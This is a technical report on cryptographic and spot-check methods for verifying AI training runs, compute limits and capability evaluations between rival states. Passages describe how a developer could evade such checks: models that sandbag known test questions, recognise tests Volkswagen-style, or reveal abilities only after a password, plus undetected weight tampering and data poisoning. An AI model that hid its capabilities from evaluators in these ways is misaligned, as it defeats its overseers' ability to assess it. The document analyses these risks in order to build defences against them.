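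ReLU is the simplest nonlinear function to handle in the backward pass. The gradient passes through unchanged where the input was positive and becomes 0 where it was negative, so the prover multiplies it by the sign value, 1 or 0, that it committed to for the forward pass. Sun and colleagues check the forward and backward rules together by combining the three equations for ReLU into one. The verifier picks a random number *r*, and the prover multiplies the second equation by *r* and the third by *r*², then adds all three. If any of the three is false, the combined equation is almost certainly false too.

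A prover of inference commits to the weights once, but full training changes the weights at every step, so each step needs a new commitment. These commitments are a large share of the prover's work when a step covers little text. In zkLLM, committing to the weights took longer than proving a forward pass over 2,048 tokens. Frontier laboratories use much larger batches. With 16 million tokens per step, the forward and backward passes would cover about 8,000 times as much text while the commitment stayed the same size, so proving the two passes would be nearly all the work.

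### Recursive proofs

Proving a million steps separately would leave the verifier with a million proofs. Stacking similar operations from many steps, as zkDL does, reduces this number, and the commitments for *N* stacked steps grow only with √*N*. But the prover needs the records of all the stacked steps, which would be a serious burden for a long run of a large model.

Kaizen instead uses recursive composition, in which each new proof also covers the checking of the one before:

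1. The prover makes a proof of the first step.
2. For the second step, it writes the verifier's checks as equations and adds them to the equations for training. The new proof shows that the second step is correct and that the prover has a valid proof of the first.
3. The third proof covers the third step and the checking of the second proof, and so on to the end of the run.

The verifier checks only the last proof. If it is valid, so was the one before it, and so on back to the initial weights. The last proof is no larger after a million steps than after ten, because each proof covers only one training step and the check of the previous proof. This works only if checking a proof takes much less computation than a training step. Otherwise, the prover would spend most of its time on the checks.

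A related technique, folding, reduces the computation needed to link each step to the previous one. At each step, the prover merges the new equations with those accumulated so far, using a random multiplier chosen after it has committed to both. It then proves the merged equations once at the end, instead of verifying the previous proof in full at every step. According to Xia and colleagues, VFT, a system for proving fine-tuning, can combine its proofs this way into one certificate for a whole run.

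Neither technique saves the prover from working through every step. For a run of *T* steps, its total work is roughly

*T* × (work to prove one step + work to add it to the previous proof)

Recursion only increases the amount in brackets. The prover can shorten the wait by using more machines. Once training is over and the prover has a record of each step, different machines can prove different steps at the same time and combine the proofs in pairs. A million proofs would take 20 rounds of pairing. The total computing and its cost would stay about the same.

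### Results for small models

Garg and colleagues started with logistic regression, a simple model with one weight for each input number. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training and proving took 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 items of 1,024 numbers each. It gives the proof's size as 350 megabytes, whereas the trained model would fit in a few kilobytes.

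In the same year, Sun and colleagues used zkDL to prove training updates to a network with 8 layers and 10 million parameters. Each update used a batch of 64 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and took less than a second to prove on a graphics processor.

Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for a simplified version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that also has about 10 million parameters, with only 16 images in each batch. At that rate, a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 3,125 steps and about 33 days of proving, and developers usually make many passes. But the verifier gets one proof of under 2 megabytes. The networks and software are too different for a direct comparison with zkDL, but some of Kaizen's extra time goes into recursion.

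Repeating the training is much quicker than proving it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method in which an auditor reruns the training. It reports that training and auditing the same kind of network takes 6 seconds per step, about 220 times less than Kaizen. That ratio implies 22 minutes for Kaizen instead of 15, so the two papers may not count the same work. To rerun the training, though, the auditor needs the data and the model, which a rival state wouldn't hand over.

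Additional rules make each step harder to prove. Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. The computer calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks the large ones, and adds random noise before updating the weights. The prover must show that it did all this with the declared noise. Liang and colleagues cite about 100 hours for one such proof on CIFAR-10. VeriDP, another system for private training, takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core and handles networks of up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds, one pass over 50,000 examples would take about five days. Rival states are more likely to want rules about dangerous data than about privacy, but a filter that examined every example would add work to each step in a similar way.

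| System | What the prover trained | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression with 1,024 inputs | 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 items, including training | 350 megabytes |
| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step of 64 images, on a graphics processor | Grows more slowly than the number of steps |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step of 16 images | Under 2 megabytes for the whole run |
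| VeriDP | Private training, up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example, on one processor core | About 4 kilobytes in tests on small networks |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step, on one A100 | Not reported |
| VFT | Fine-tuning on texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, on two to four chips | One certificate can cover a whole run |

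### Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters

VeriLoRA can handle models a thousand times larger than Kaizen's because it proves a much easier kind of training. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix *W* has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and, for example, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, *A* and *B* have 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many as *W*.

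The prover commits to the original weights once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds depending on the model, and reuses the commitment at every step. The prover also doesn't need the weight gradient *X*<sup>T</sup>*G* for the original matrices, and the optimiser updates only the added weights. In pre-training, every weight changes, so none of these savings apply.

Even so, proving one step on a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds. Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on texts of 2,048 tokens and measured 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. The larger model needed more than 40 gigabytes of chip memory. Checking each proof took 40 to 47 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for VFT, so a rival that had to check thousands of VeriLoRA steps separately would need substantial computing of its own.

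Longer texts take less proving time per token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a 64-token text took 38 seconds to prove, and a text 32 times as long took less than 7 times as much time. This is partly because opening the commitment to the original weights takes about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length.

VeriLoRA reports an overhead of about 1,000 times a normal fine-tuning step. Xia and colleagues report 11,100 times for the 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, but this looks too high because it implies that a normal step takes 23 milliseconds. An A100 at peak speed would need about 180 milliseconds to run the whole model forwards and backwards, so the step they timed probably covered only part of the model.

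A proof of fine-tuning could still be useful between rivals. If two states had already tested and accepted a base model, the proof would show that a later version came from that model through a declared procedure. It would not show how the base model was trained, and that training uses most of the computing that a training limit is meant to control.

### The estimate of 500,000

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving training, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues. They also cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. At that overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

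Baker and colleagues' figure isn't about training, however. It comes from a footnote with a rough calculation for inference, which compares zkLLM's proving time with the speed at which the same 13-billion-parameter model normally writes text on an A100:

803 seconds per token × 668 tokens per second ≈ 536,000

This counts zkLLM's proof of 2,048 tokens as a proof of one. Correcting for this gives

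(803 ÷ 2,048) × 668 ≈ 262

That figure is too low for training, because a chip processes existing text faster than it generates new text. At about half its peak speed, an A100 needs roughly a third of a second for a forward pass over 2,048 tokens through this model. By that measure, zkLLM's overhead is a little over 2,000. This is closer to VeriLoRA's 1,000, though nobody has measured the overhead for pre-training a large language model.

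The true overhead depends mostly on whether the proof has to follow the chip's floating-point arithmetic. If it does, the proof can't use sumcheck's shortcut for matrix products. Under the assumptions of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a chip could then prove only about 11,000 multiply-and-add operations per second, while an H100 performs about 200 trillion per second in training. The overhead would be close to 20 billion, so 500,000 looks optimistic.

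The table applies these overheads to a $100 million training run, assuming an hour of proving costs as much as an hour of training on the same chips.

| Basis of the estimate | Overhead | Cost of proving every step |
|---|---|---|
| Every floating-point operation, without sumcheck | About 20 billion | 2 billion billion dollars |
| Baker and colleagues' estimate | 500,000 | 50 trillion dollars |
| VeriLoRA's overhead for fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 100 billion dollars |
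| FlashProve's overhead for inference | 72 to 94 | 7 to 9 billion dollars |

With a 1,000-fold overhead, proving a three-month run would take 250 years on the chips that did the training. The last row is an optimistic extrapolation, which assumes that the laboratory trains using integer arithmetic and that someone extends FlashProve to the backward pass and the optimiser without making it less efficient.

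### What could lower the cost

Faster provers could further reduce the computation required. Large batches should reduce the overhead of proving matrix products, because sumcheck's extra work grows more slowly than the multiplication itself. But the prover still has to process and commit to intermediate results for every token in every layer, and that work grows in proportion to batch size.

Special hardware may help too. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. One custom chip, UniZK, is on average 46 times as fast as a graphics processor. However, only three of the designs had been tested on neural networks, and none on a language model. Speeding up one part of a prover also speeds up the whole proof by less, because the other parts take as long as before. A system called Chimera made sumcheck about 8 times faster, but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64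 times faster.

Even with a whole-number training prover ten times as efficient as FlashProve, proving the 100-million-dollar run would cost over 700 million dollars. A laboratory might refuse to pay that much, even if its government could afford it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think verification has to add less than 10 percent to the cost of training, which would require a prover about 700 times as efficient as FlashProve.

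Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of training and proving alike, so the ratio between the two wouldn't change. Laboratories also tend to spend the savings on larger runs, and a run with ten times as many operations needs about ten times as much proving. Shorter proofs and faster checking would help the verifier, but the prover does nearly all the computation.

Proving only a random sample of the steps would reduce the amount of proving, which would no longer have to grow with the length of the run. Nobody has yet built a design of this kind, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the required changes to training would add 2 to 10 percent to its cost, not counting the proofs of the sampled steps.

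## What can be proved about a finished model without proving how it was trained?

A laboratory can prove how a finished model performs on chosen data, such as its score on a safety test, by proving only the model's forward passes. The proof leaves out backpropagation and the optimiser, so the time it takes doesn't depend on how many steps the model was trained for. But it gives no evidence about the training run, and a rival can rely on the score only if the laboratory couldn't prepare the model for the test.

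### Committing before the test

Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT to prevent this kind of preparation. The prover is the trainer of the model and the verifier is an auditor, and they act in a fixed order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss (how badly it predicts a text), and the range of results it will accept.
2. The trainer turns the model's architecture and the measure into a fixed set of equations, then commits to the weights.
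3. Only now does the auditor pick the test texts and send them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves the result.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and its own copy of the texts, and accepts if the result lies in the range.

The auditor also recomputes the lookup tables in the last step. A trainer that could change the table for an activation function could change the function itself. In symbols, the trainer proves that

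*v* = *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*))

where *S* stands for the auditor's texts, *L* for the measure and *v* for the result. The weights θ stay secret.

A state must commit to its model's weights before it sees the test questions. Suppose two states agree that no model may correctly answer more than 30 out of 100 questions about making chemical weapons, and one state has a model that can answer 80 percent of such questions. If that state sees the 100 questions first, it can train the model to get only those questions wrong and then commit to the altered weights. The model scores 0 and the proof is valid, but the model can still answer 80 percent of other questions about making chemical weapons.

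If the state must commit to its model before the auditor draws 100 questions at random from a secret pool of 10,000, a model that can answer 80% of the pool has an expected score of 80. If the state had stolen 500 of the questions and trained the model to fail them, about 5 of those would come up, and the expected score would fall only to 76. Committing before the draw also stops a trainer that wants a high score from memorising the answers.

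The trainer learns the questions during the test, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. The two sides also have to limit repeated attempts. A model that can answer 40 percent of the questions in the pool has about a 2.5 percent chance of answering 30 or fewer in a random set of 100. If 30 were the most a model could answer and still pass, a trainer that could commit to 27 slightly different versions and report only the lowest score would have almost a one in two chance of passing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a commercial model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. The states should therefore keep a record of every commitment and every failed test.

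### How long zkLLMPoT takes

Liang and colleagues give these times for texts of 512 tokens on one A100:

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving the result |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 175 seconds | 58.8 seconds |
| Llama, 1.1 billion | 138 seconds | 53.2 seconds |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 seconds | 42.4 seconds |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 seconds | 41.0 seconds |

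Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. The proofs for the four smaller models are about 18 to 21 megabytes.

These figures are sums of separate measurements, and they cover only the main operations in a forward pass. The researchers timed operations such as matrix products and softmax on made-up numbers, using the dimensions of real models. They then multiplied each time by the number of times a model performs that operation and added up the results. For the comparison across model sizes, they interpolated the times for nonlinear functions. They describe a protocol that joins all the operations into one proof and hides the weights, but they don't report running a complete proof on a real model.

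The estimates are plausible, though. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 512 tokens is about 4 tokens per second. zkLLM, whose code zkLLMPoT partly reuses, proved 2.5 tokens per second on the same type of chip with texts four times as long. FlashProve has since proved complete forward passes through a much larger model, and an auditor could use it with the same commit-then-challenge order.

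Proving time grows more slowly than model size. Between the smallest and largest models in the comparison, the number of parameters rises 104-fold and the proving time only about 8-fold. Sumcheck keeps the proving time for matrix products low, and softmax takes up more than half of the total proving time in the four smaller models. The time to commit to the weights grows almost in proportion to their number, reaching about half an hour at 13 billion parameters, but the trainer makes this commitment only once per model.

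### Earlier proofs of test scores

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a test score for almost any type of model. The paper's software makes a separate proof for each test item, and every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so anyone can check that a single model produced all the results.

The models were tiny. The largest, part of an image generator, had about 1.07 million parameters and took 142 seconds per proof. A language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds per proof, or about 46 minutes (Balan and colleagues mistakenly say 46 seconds). It also required a 219-gigabyte proving key, the file a prover needs to make proofs. Each token the language model wrote needed its own proof, so proving a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours on one machine.

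If a laboratory publishes the individual proofs together, a rival sees all the model's answers and could use them to train a copy of the model or to calculate scores that the laboratory never agreed to reveal. South and colleagues therefore suggest a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This is harder for programming tests, because the proof would also have to cover running the code that the model wrote.

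South and colleagues' system uses public benchmarks, which a developer can see before it commits to a model. They acknowledge that a developer could tune a model to those benchmarks, serve that same model and pass every check, even if the model was bad at everything else. An auditor could prevent this by choosing new test data after the developer commits.

### Audits of the training data

An auditor may also want to know what a model learned from. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system built for such questions. The trainer commits to its dataset and weights, and the auditor can ask for the result of any agreed calculation on either. The researchers tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, a small image-recognition network, and on a simple film recommender, and estimated the costs from the price of renting cloud computers.

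| Audit | Amount of data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system ranks a film unfairly low, to within 5 percentage points | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Whether training images resemble a copyrighted one | 1,020 images | $108 |
| How recommendations change after a change in training | Two full training runs | $8,456 |

The numbers of samples in the first two rows come from a standard statistical formula, the Hoeffding bound:

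*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives 600 samples for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1. The formula also applies to the share of questions a language model answers correctly. If each question and answer took 512 tokens, zkLLMPoT's estimate for a model with 13 billion parameters implies about 22 hours of proving for 600 questions and 23 days for 14,979. An auditor can reduce the time by using more chips, or by accepting a wider margin and setting a stricter limit to compensate.

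The copyright audit is the closest to what a rival might want, because the same method could search a dataset for texts about weapons. The audit cost about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking a billion documents would cost $100 million, though comparing texts could cost much more or much less than comparing images.

A data audit also requires a proof of training, which shows that the committed dataset produced the committed weights. Without one, the trainer can commit to a harmless dataset that it never used and pass the audit. ZKAudit includes such a proof, which is feasible for MobileNet v2 but not for a frontier model. Even with that proof, ZKAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the dataset. The auditor would have to think of a calculation that finds them.

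### What a score can support

The trainer can certify many different measures with nearly the same proof. On a set of questions with known answers, the measure can be the number of correct replies. On a set of harmful requests, it can be the share that the model refuses. A fairness gap is the difference between the model's losses on two sets of data, for example texts about two groups of people:

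*v* = *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*<sub>0</sub>)) − *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*<sub>1</sub>))

Only the last part of the calculation changes. In zkLLMPoT, the final layer, which produces the scores for each token, accounts for at most 1.5 percent of the proving time. A measure that requires more forward passes takes correspondingly longer to prove.

An auditor can learn something about a model's training from its loss. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on biomedical texts reduced the loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised the loss on the original type of text from 1.19 to 1.63. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so the drop of 0.33 means these probabilities rose by a typical factor of e^0.33, or about 1.4. An auditor that saw this pattern in a supposedly general model might suspect that the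 trainer had specialised it in biology, but would need results from comparable models to know what loss to expect.

The loss on a single document can also suggest that the document was in the training data. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave each correct token a probability of about 5 percent, while a loss of 0.1 means about 90 percent. If a model predicts a long, unusual document that well, it has probably memorised it. A high loss doesn't show that the document was absent, because models don't memorise everything they read. The auditor could also use the test to spy, by submitting a stolen document to find out whether the trainer had used it. The trainer would therefore want to help decide which measures and texts the auditor may use.

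A model's score cannot show that its training run stayed under a compute limit. Two runs of very different sizes can produce models with the same score, for instance because one laboratory has better data or methods. A state that broke the limit could also commit to a copy of the model saved early in the run, when it was still weak, and keep the final version secret.

A test of dangerous abilities has a similar weakness. If a model fails all 1,000 questions that an auditor drew at random from a large pool, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model would answer fewer than about 0.3 percent of the pool correctly. This confidence doesn't extend to kinds of questions missing from the pool, or to what the model could do with better instructions, software tools or a little more training.

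A trainer could also teach the model to behave differently during tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this risk with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official test, and turned down the emission controls at all other times. A language model could learn to fail any question that looks like part of a test, or to reveal an ability only after a password. The commitment guarantees that the auditor tested the right weights, but the hidden behaviour can be in those weights.

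Refusals can also make a model's capabilities harder to test. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators often need a version without such safeguards to measure what it can do. That version has different weights and therefore a different commitment from the released model. A state could submit a weak model for the test and claim that it was the released model without its safeguards. Even if the two sides required tests of both versions, they would need evidence that one came from the other, such as a proof of the fine-tuning that added the safeguards.

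### When the questions are secret too

In zkLLMPoT, the trainer must see the test texts because it runs the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that the systems of South and colleagues and of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also let the model's owner see the whole audit. A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secrets, but in a test of dangerous abilities the verifier may have secrets too. Good questions about biological weapons can contain dangerous information, and they show a rival what the verifier's experts know. The verifier could ask only harmless questions on related subjects, but the score would be weaker evidence about the ability that matters.

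Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test. Rival states would struggle to agree on one, since it would hold some of the most valuable secrets of both. Another option is multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. The versions that withstand cheating require the parties to exchange a lot of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an image network with just eight layers this way could require up to 5 petabytes of data transfer. A test needs far less computation than training, but a frontier model is vastly larger than that network.

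The two sides could instead put both secrets into a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it runs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a rehearsal in which the UK AI Safety Institute ran biology questions on a model supplied by Anthropic. The model was GPT-2 and the questions were public, so neither side risked revealing a secret. The evaluation took less than two hours.

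In November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions in an enclave on an H100. They reported that the enclave added less than 5 percent to the computation, far below the overhead of any zero-knowledge proof of a language model. But both sides had to trust that the chip makers and the cloud operator wouldn't collude. Google owned the model, operated the cloud and verified the enclave's signed report, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code. The evaluators accepted these conditions, but a rival government probably wouldn't.

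*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties want to trust only cryptography, and enclaves where they trust the hardware. A safety test before a model's release is an occasional audit, so the proving time is tolerable. The states would then have to decide whether the auditor could safely reveal its questions.

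Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for the trainer to challenge an unfair test. *TRUCE* (2024) raises the problem of checking a benchmark's quality without seeing it. For example, an auditor could fail a rival's model by marking harmless answers as dangerous. South and colleagues suggest that the owner of a private benchmark publish its hash and prove selected facts about it separately. Such a proof could show how many questions carry each topic label, but someone would still have to read the questions to judge whether the labels and the marking were fair.

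## Could spot checks make a proof of frontier training affordable?

Spot checks could in theory make a proof of frontier training affordable. For a $100 million training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a set of random checks would cost about $326,000, and that preparing for them would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Proving every floating-point operation would cost about 20 billion times as much as the run. But nobody has built the system, and most of the cost figures come from calculations rather than experiments. Random checks can also miss cheating that affects only a few steps.

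### From rerunning to proving

Researchers proposed checking random parts of a training run well before 2026. Balan and colleagues describe two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly selected training iterations to customers who rent computing power. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a version for verifying compliance with rules on AI. The developer saves its training code, the sequence of training data and regular snapshots of the weights, but gives the verifier only hashes of them. The verifier selects parts of the run, and a computer cluster that both sides trust reruns those parts and reports whether they pass.

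Rival states would struggle to agree on such a cluster, because it would have access to the weights and the data. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee rerun parts of the training instead, but this requires the initial model and the dataset to be public. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues let the laboratory do the rerun on its own chips and then prove in zero knowledge that the results match what it committed to during training.

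### What the laboratory publishes

Before training, the laboratory writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step. It lists the operations in each layer and their dimensions, the number format, the optimiser, the order in which chips add up their results, and a random seed. The seed determines which texts go into which step, so the laboratory can't rearrange them later to explain a suspicious result. The laboratory publishes only a hash of the specification, along with Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights.

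During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six sets of numbers in every layer: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values for attention, and attention's output. For Llama 3.1 405B, these numbers take up about 35 gigabytes for every 2,048 tokens. After each step, the laboratory publishes the roots and a commitment to the new weights. Each published entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old step would visibly change every later entry.

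The laboratory must not know which parts the auditor will check until the record is complete. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose this order:

1. Before training, the auditor chooses a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The laboratory trains the model and publishes its record.
3. The auditor signs the last entry, which freezes the record.
4. The auditor reveals its number, and both sides calculate from it which steps, layers and entries to check.

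The auditor's commitment protects the laboratory by preventing the auditor from studying the record and then aiming its challenges at whatever looks most revealing. The laboratory fails the check if it can't answer a challenge, so it has to keep the data behind every root or be able to recreate it. To limit storage, the two sides can divide the run into periods and repeat the procedure for each.

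### Why the auditor also watches the network

The published roots show that someone computed these numbers, but not that the declared cluster did so during the declared run. The auditor therefore needs a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In a large training run, chips in different servers exchange results at every step. The tap hashes this traffic into its own Merkle tree. If the auditor later challenges a number that crossed the network, the laboratory must prove that the number appears both in the laboratory's record and at the right place in the tap's record.

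The two records use different hash functions. The laboratory uses Poseidon, which needs only about 1,500 constraints to prove that an item belongs to a committed set. Poseidon is far too slow for the tap, which has to keep up with the network, so the tap uses SHA-256. SHA-256 runs very fast on ordinary hardware but needs about 150,000 constraints for a similar proof. These larger proofs add little to the total proving work, because the auditor opens the tap's record only for numbers that crossed the network.

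*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using taps to hash all the information that enters or leaves a data centre, without needing chips that both sides trust. A rival's device inside a data centre is a security risk, and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way to limit it without either side having to trust the other's chips. A glass splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the laboratory a copy of everything the tap sends, which the laboratory checks by recomputing the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. A device controlled by the laboratory then receives the signal and sends out a fresh one at randomised times, so the tap can't hide data in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the auditor's side, so the auditor can see whether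 the laboratory altered the hashes.

Tapping the traffic between servers is harder because there is much more of it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data centre costs, while taps on its internal network would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent. Cankaya expects the internal taps to record random samples of the traffic, but the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs a complete record because the auditor may challenge any message and also counts the exchanges. The estimated overhead of 2 to 10 percent doesn't include the price of the taps.

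Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also add a secret key to the tap's hash so that the auditor can't guess the traffic's contents and check the guess against the hash. The laboratory and the tap share this key, so a hash alone doesn't prove that the tap made it. The design assumes that the tap is not compromised and doesn't collude with the laboratory. Two rivals would need another safeguard, such as a signature with a key that only the auditor's device holds.

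### Answering a challenge

A small network on two servers shows how a check works. The first server multiplies the inputs by a table of weights, applies ReLU and sends the result to the second server. Suppose the auditor challenges one entry of the product, for which the inputs are (2, −1, 3) and the weights are (4, 5, 1). The entry should be 2 × 4 − 1 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 6. The laboratory reruns the step and proves that:

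1. its specification matches the published hash
2. (2, −1, 3) is the right row of the committed inputs, and (4, 5, 1) is the right column of the committed weights
3. multiplying and adding them, with the chip's rounding, gives 6
4. 6 is the committed entry of the product, and ReLU leaves it unchanged
5. 6 appears at the right place in the tap's record of the message to the second server.

The auditor sees the roots and learns that the check passed, but it sees none of these numbers, not even the 6.

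The laboratory makes the proof in a zkVM. A zkVM is normally a poor choice for neural networks. An ordinary program inside it would need about 1,000 processor cycles to emulate one floating-point multiplication and addition, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add eight special circuits, called precompiles, for common operations. The multiply-and-add precompile needs about 90 constraints. The zkVM also only checks selected results that the laboratory's chips have already computed, rather than rerunning the training step, so its work depends on the number of checks.

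### The genesis proof, the step proof and the compute limit

The genesis proof shows that the laboratory's system follows the specification when training begins. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the laboratory runs one complete training step on them, starting from the initial weights. It then proves that it used those items and followed the specification. Because it doesn't know the items in advance, it can't prepare a fake step. With a small batch of 128 items, the proof would cost about $1,000.

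But the genesis proof doesn't show that the initial weights are untrained, a problem that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave to a later version. If the two sides generated the seed for these weights together, spot checks would be enough to show this, because a trained model's weights would differ almost everywhere from the random numbers generated from the seed.

The laboratory repeats only the step proof throughout the run. This proof covers the steps, layers and entries the auditor selected and checks the links between them. The output root of one layer must be the input root of the next, and the new weights must follow from the old weights and the gradients. The laboratory can combine all these proofs into one proof of about 200 kilobytes.

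For a compute limit, each step proof also includes the running total of operations. Only the selected steps have proofs, so the additions to the total at other steps are unproved. But the specification fixes the number of operations per step, so the total for the run is that number times the number of steps. To exceed the limit, the laboratory would have to use a larger model, more steps or more data than it declared.

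| Violation | How the auditor could notice |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The weights don't fit the declared shape, so opening one of them fails |
| More layers | The gradient at the last declared layer doesn't follow from the declared calculation |
| More steps | The tap counts more exchanges between servers than the record allows |
| More data | Some steps use texts that aren't in the committed dataset |

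The auditor can detect extra data with very few checks. If the laboratory trains on α times as much data as it declared, a random check finds a declared text with probability 1/α. With *Q* checks, the auditor detects the violation with probability

1 − α<sup>−*Q*</sup>

If the laboratory used twice as much data as it declared, seven checks would have a 99.2 percent chance of detecting this. A 99 percent chance of detection would require two checks if it used ten times as much data as declared, and 49 if it used 10 percent more.

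Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verifying a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000. This is the cheapest claim to verify, because exceeding the limit by a useful amount changes so much of the run. They also want to support other claims, such as that a run included no reinforcement learning or that a public filter would flag less than a certain share of the data, but these would need more checks. Cankaya doubts that a total number of operations is enough to catch covert AI development, since it is little evidence of what a model is for or whether a state has deployed it.

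### How many entries should the auditor check?

As with random audits of a model's replies, if a share *f* of the entries in a matrix is wrong, *k* checks miss every error with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*fk*</sup>

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want this probability to be 10^−20 when 1 percent of the entries are wrong. The natural logarithm of 10^20 is 46.05, so *k* has to be 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605. Smaller errors are much more likely to escape:

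| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them all | Checks needed to reduce the chance to 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^−211 | 437 |
| 1% | 10^−20 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 63% | About 460,500 |

For a batch of 2,048 tokens, the query matrix in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 33.6 million entries, so an error rate of 0.01 percent would still leave about 3,400 of them wrong. Errors on that scale hardly matter for a compute limit, because falsifying so few results wouldn't hide a larger model or a longer run.

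A small alteration that spot checks missed could matter for claims about what the model learned. A laboratory that altered 0.01 percent of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B could set about 40 million weights, and would choose those with the most effect. Nobody knows how much hidden behaviour a laboratory could add this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem how small a deviation a cheater could exploit.

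If the laboratory changes one entry and then computes honestly from the changed value, every later result is consistent with it, and the changed entry is the only error in the network. Sumcheck would catch even a single wrong entry, but it can't handle the floating-point arithmetic of real training chips.

A small alteration is easier to detect if it is repeated across training steps. If 0.01 percent of one matrix is wrong in every step, a proof that samples this matrix has a 63 percent chance of missing the errors, but the chance that ten such proofs all miss them is only 1 percent. To avoid detection, a cheater has to make few errors and confine them to a few steps.

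The checks on attention are weaker. A chip computes attention without storing the intermediate results, so the proof has to redo the calculation over the whole text for each sampled entry. To limit this computation, the auditor checks only 500 entries of attention's output. If 1 percent of all the output's entries were wrong, the auditor would miss the errors with a probability of 0.7 percent. If 0.1 percent were wrong, that probability would be 61 percent.

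### How many steps should the auditor check?

The same formula applies to the steps of a run. If the auditor selects 1,000 of 100,000 steps, it will almost certainly notice widespread cheating but will probably miss a brief violation. The table's figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false step it selects.

| False steps | Share of the run | Chance that the auditor selects none of them |
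|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 99% |

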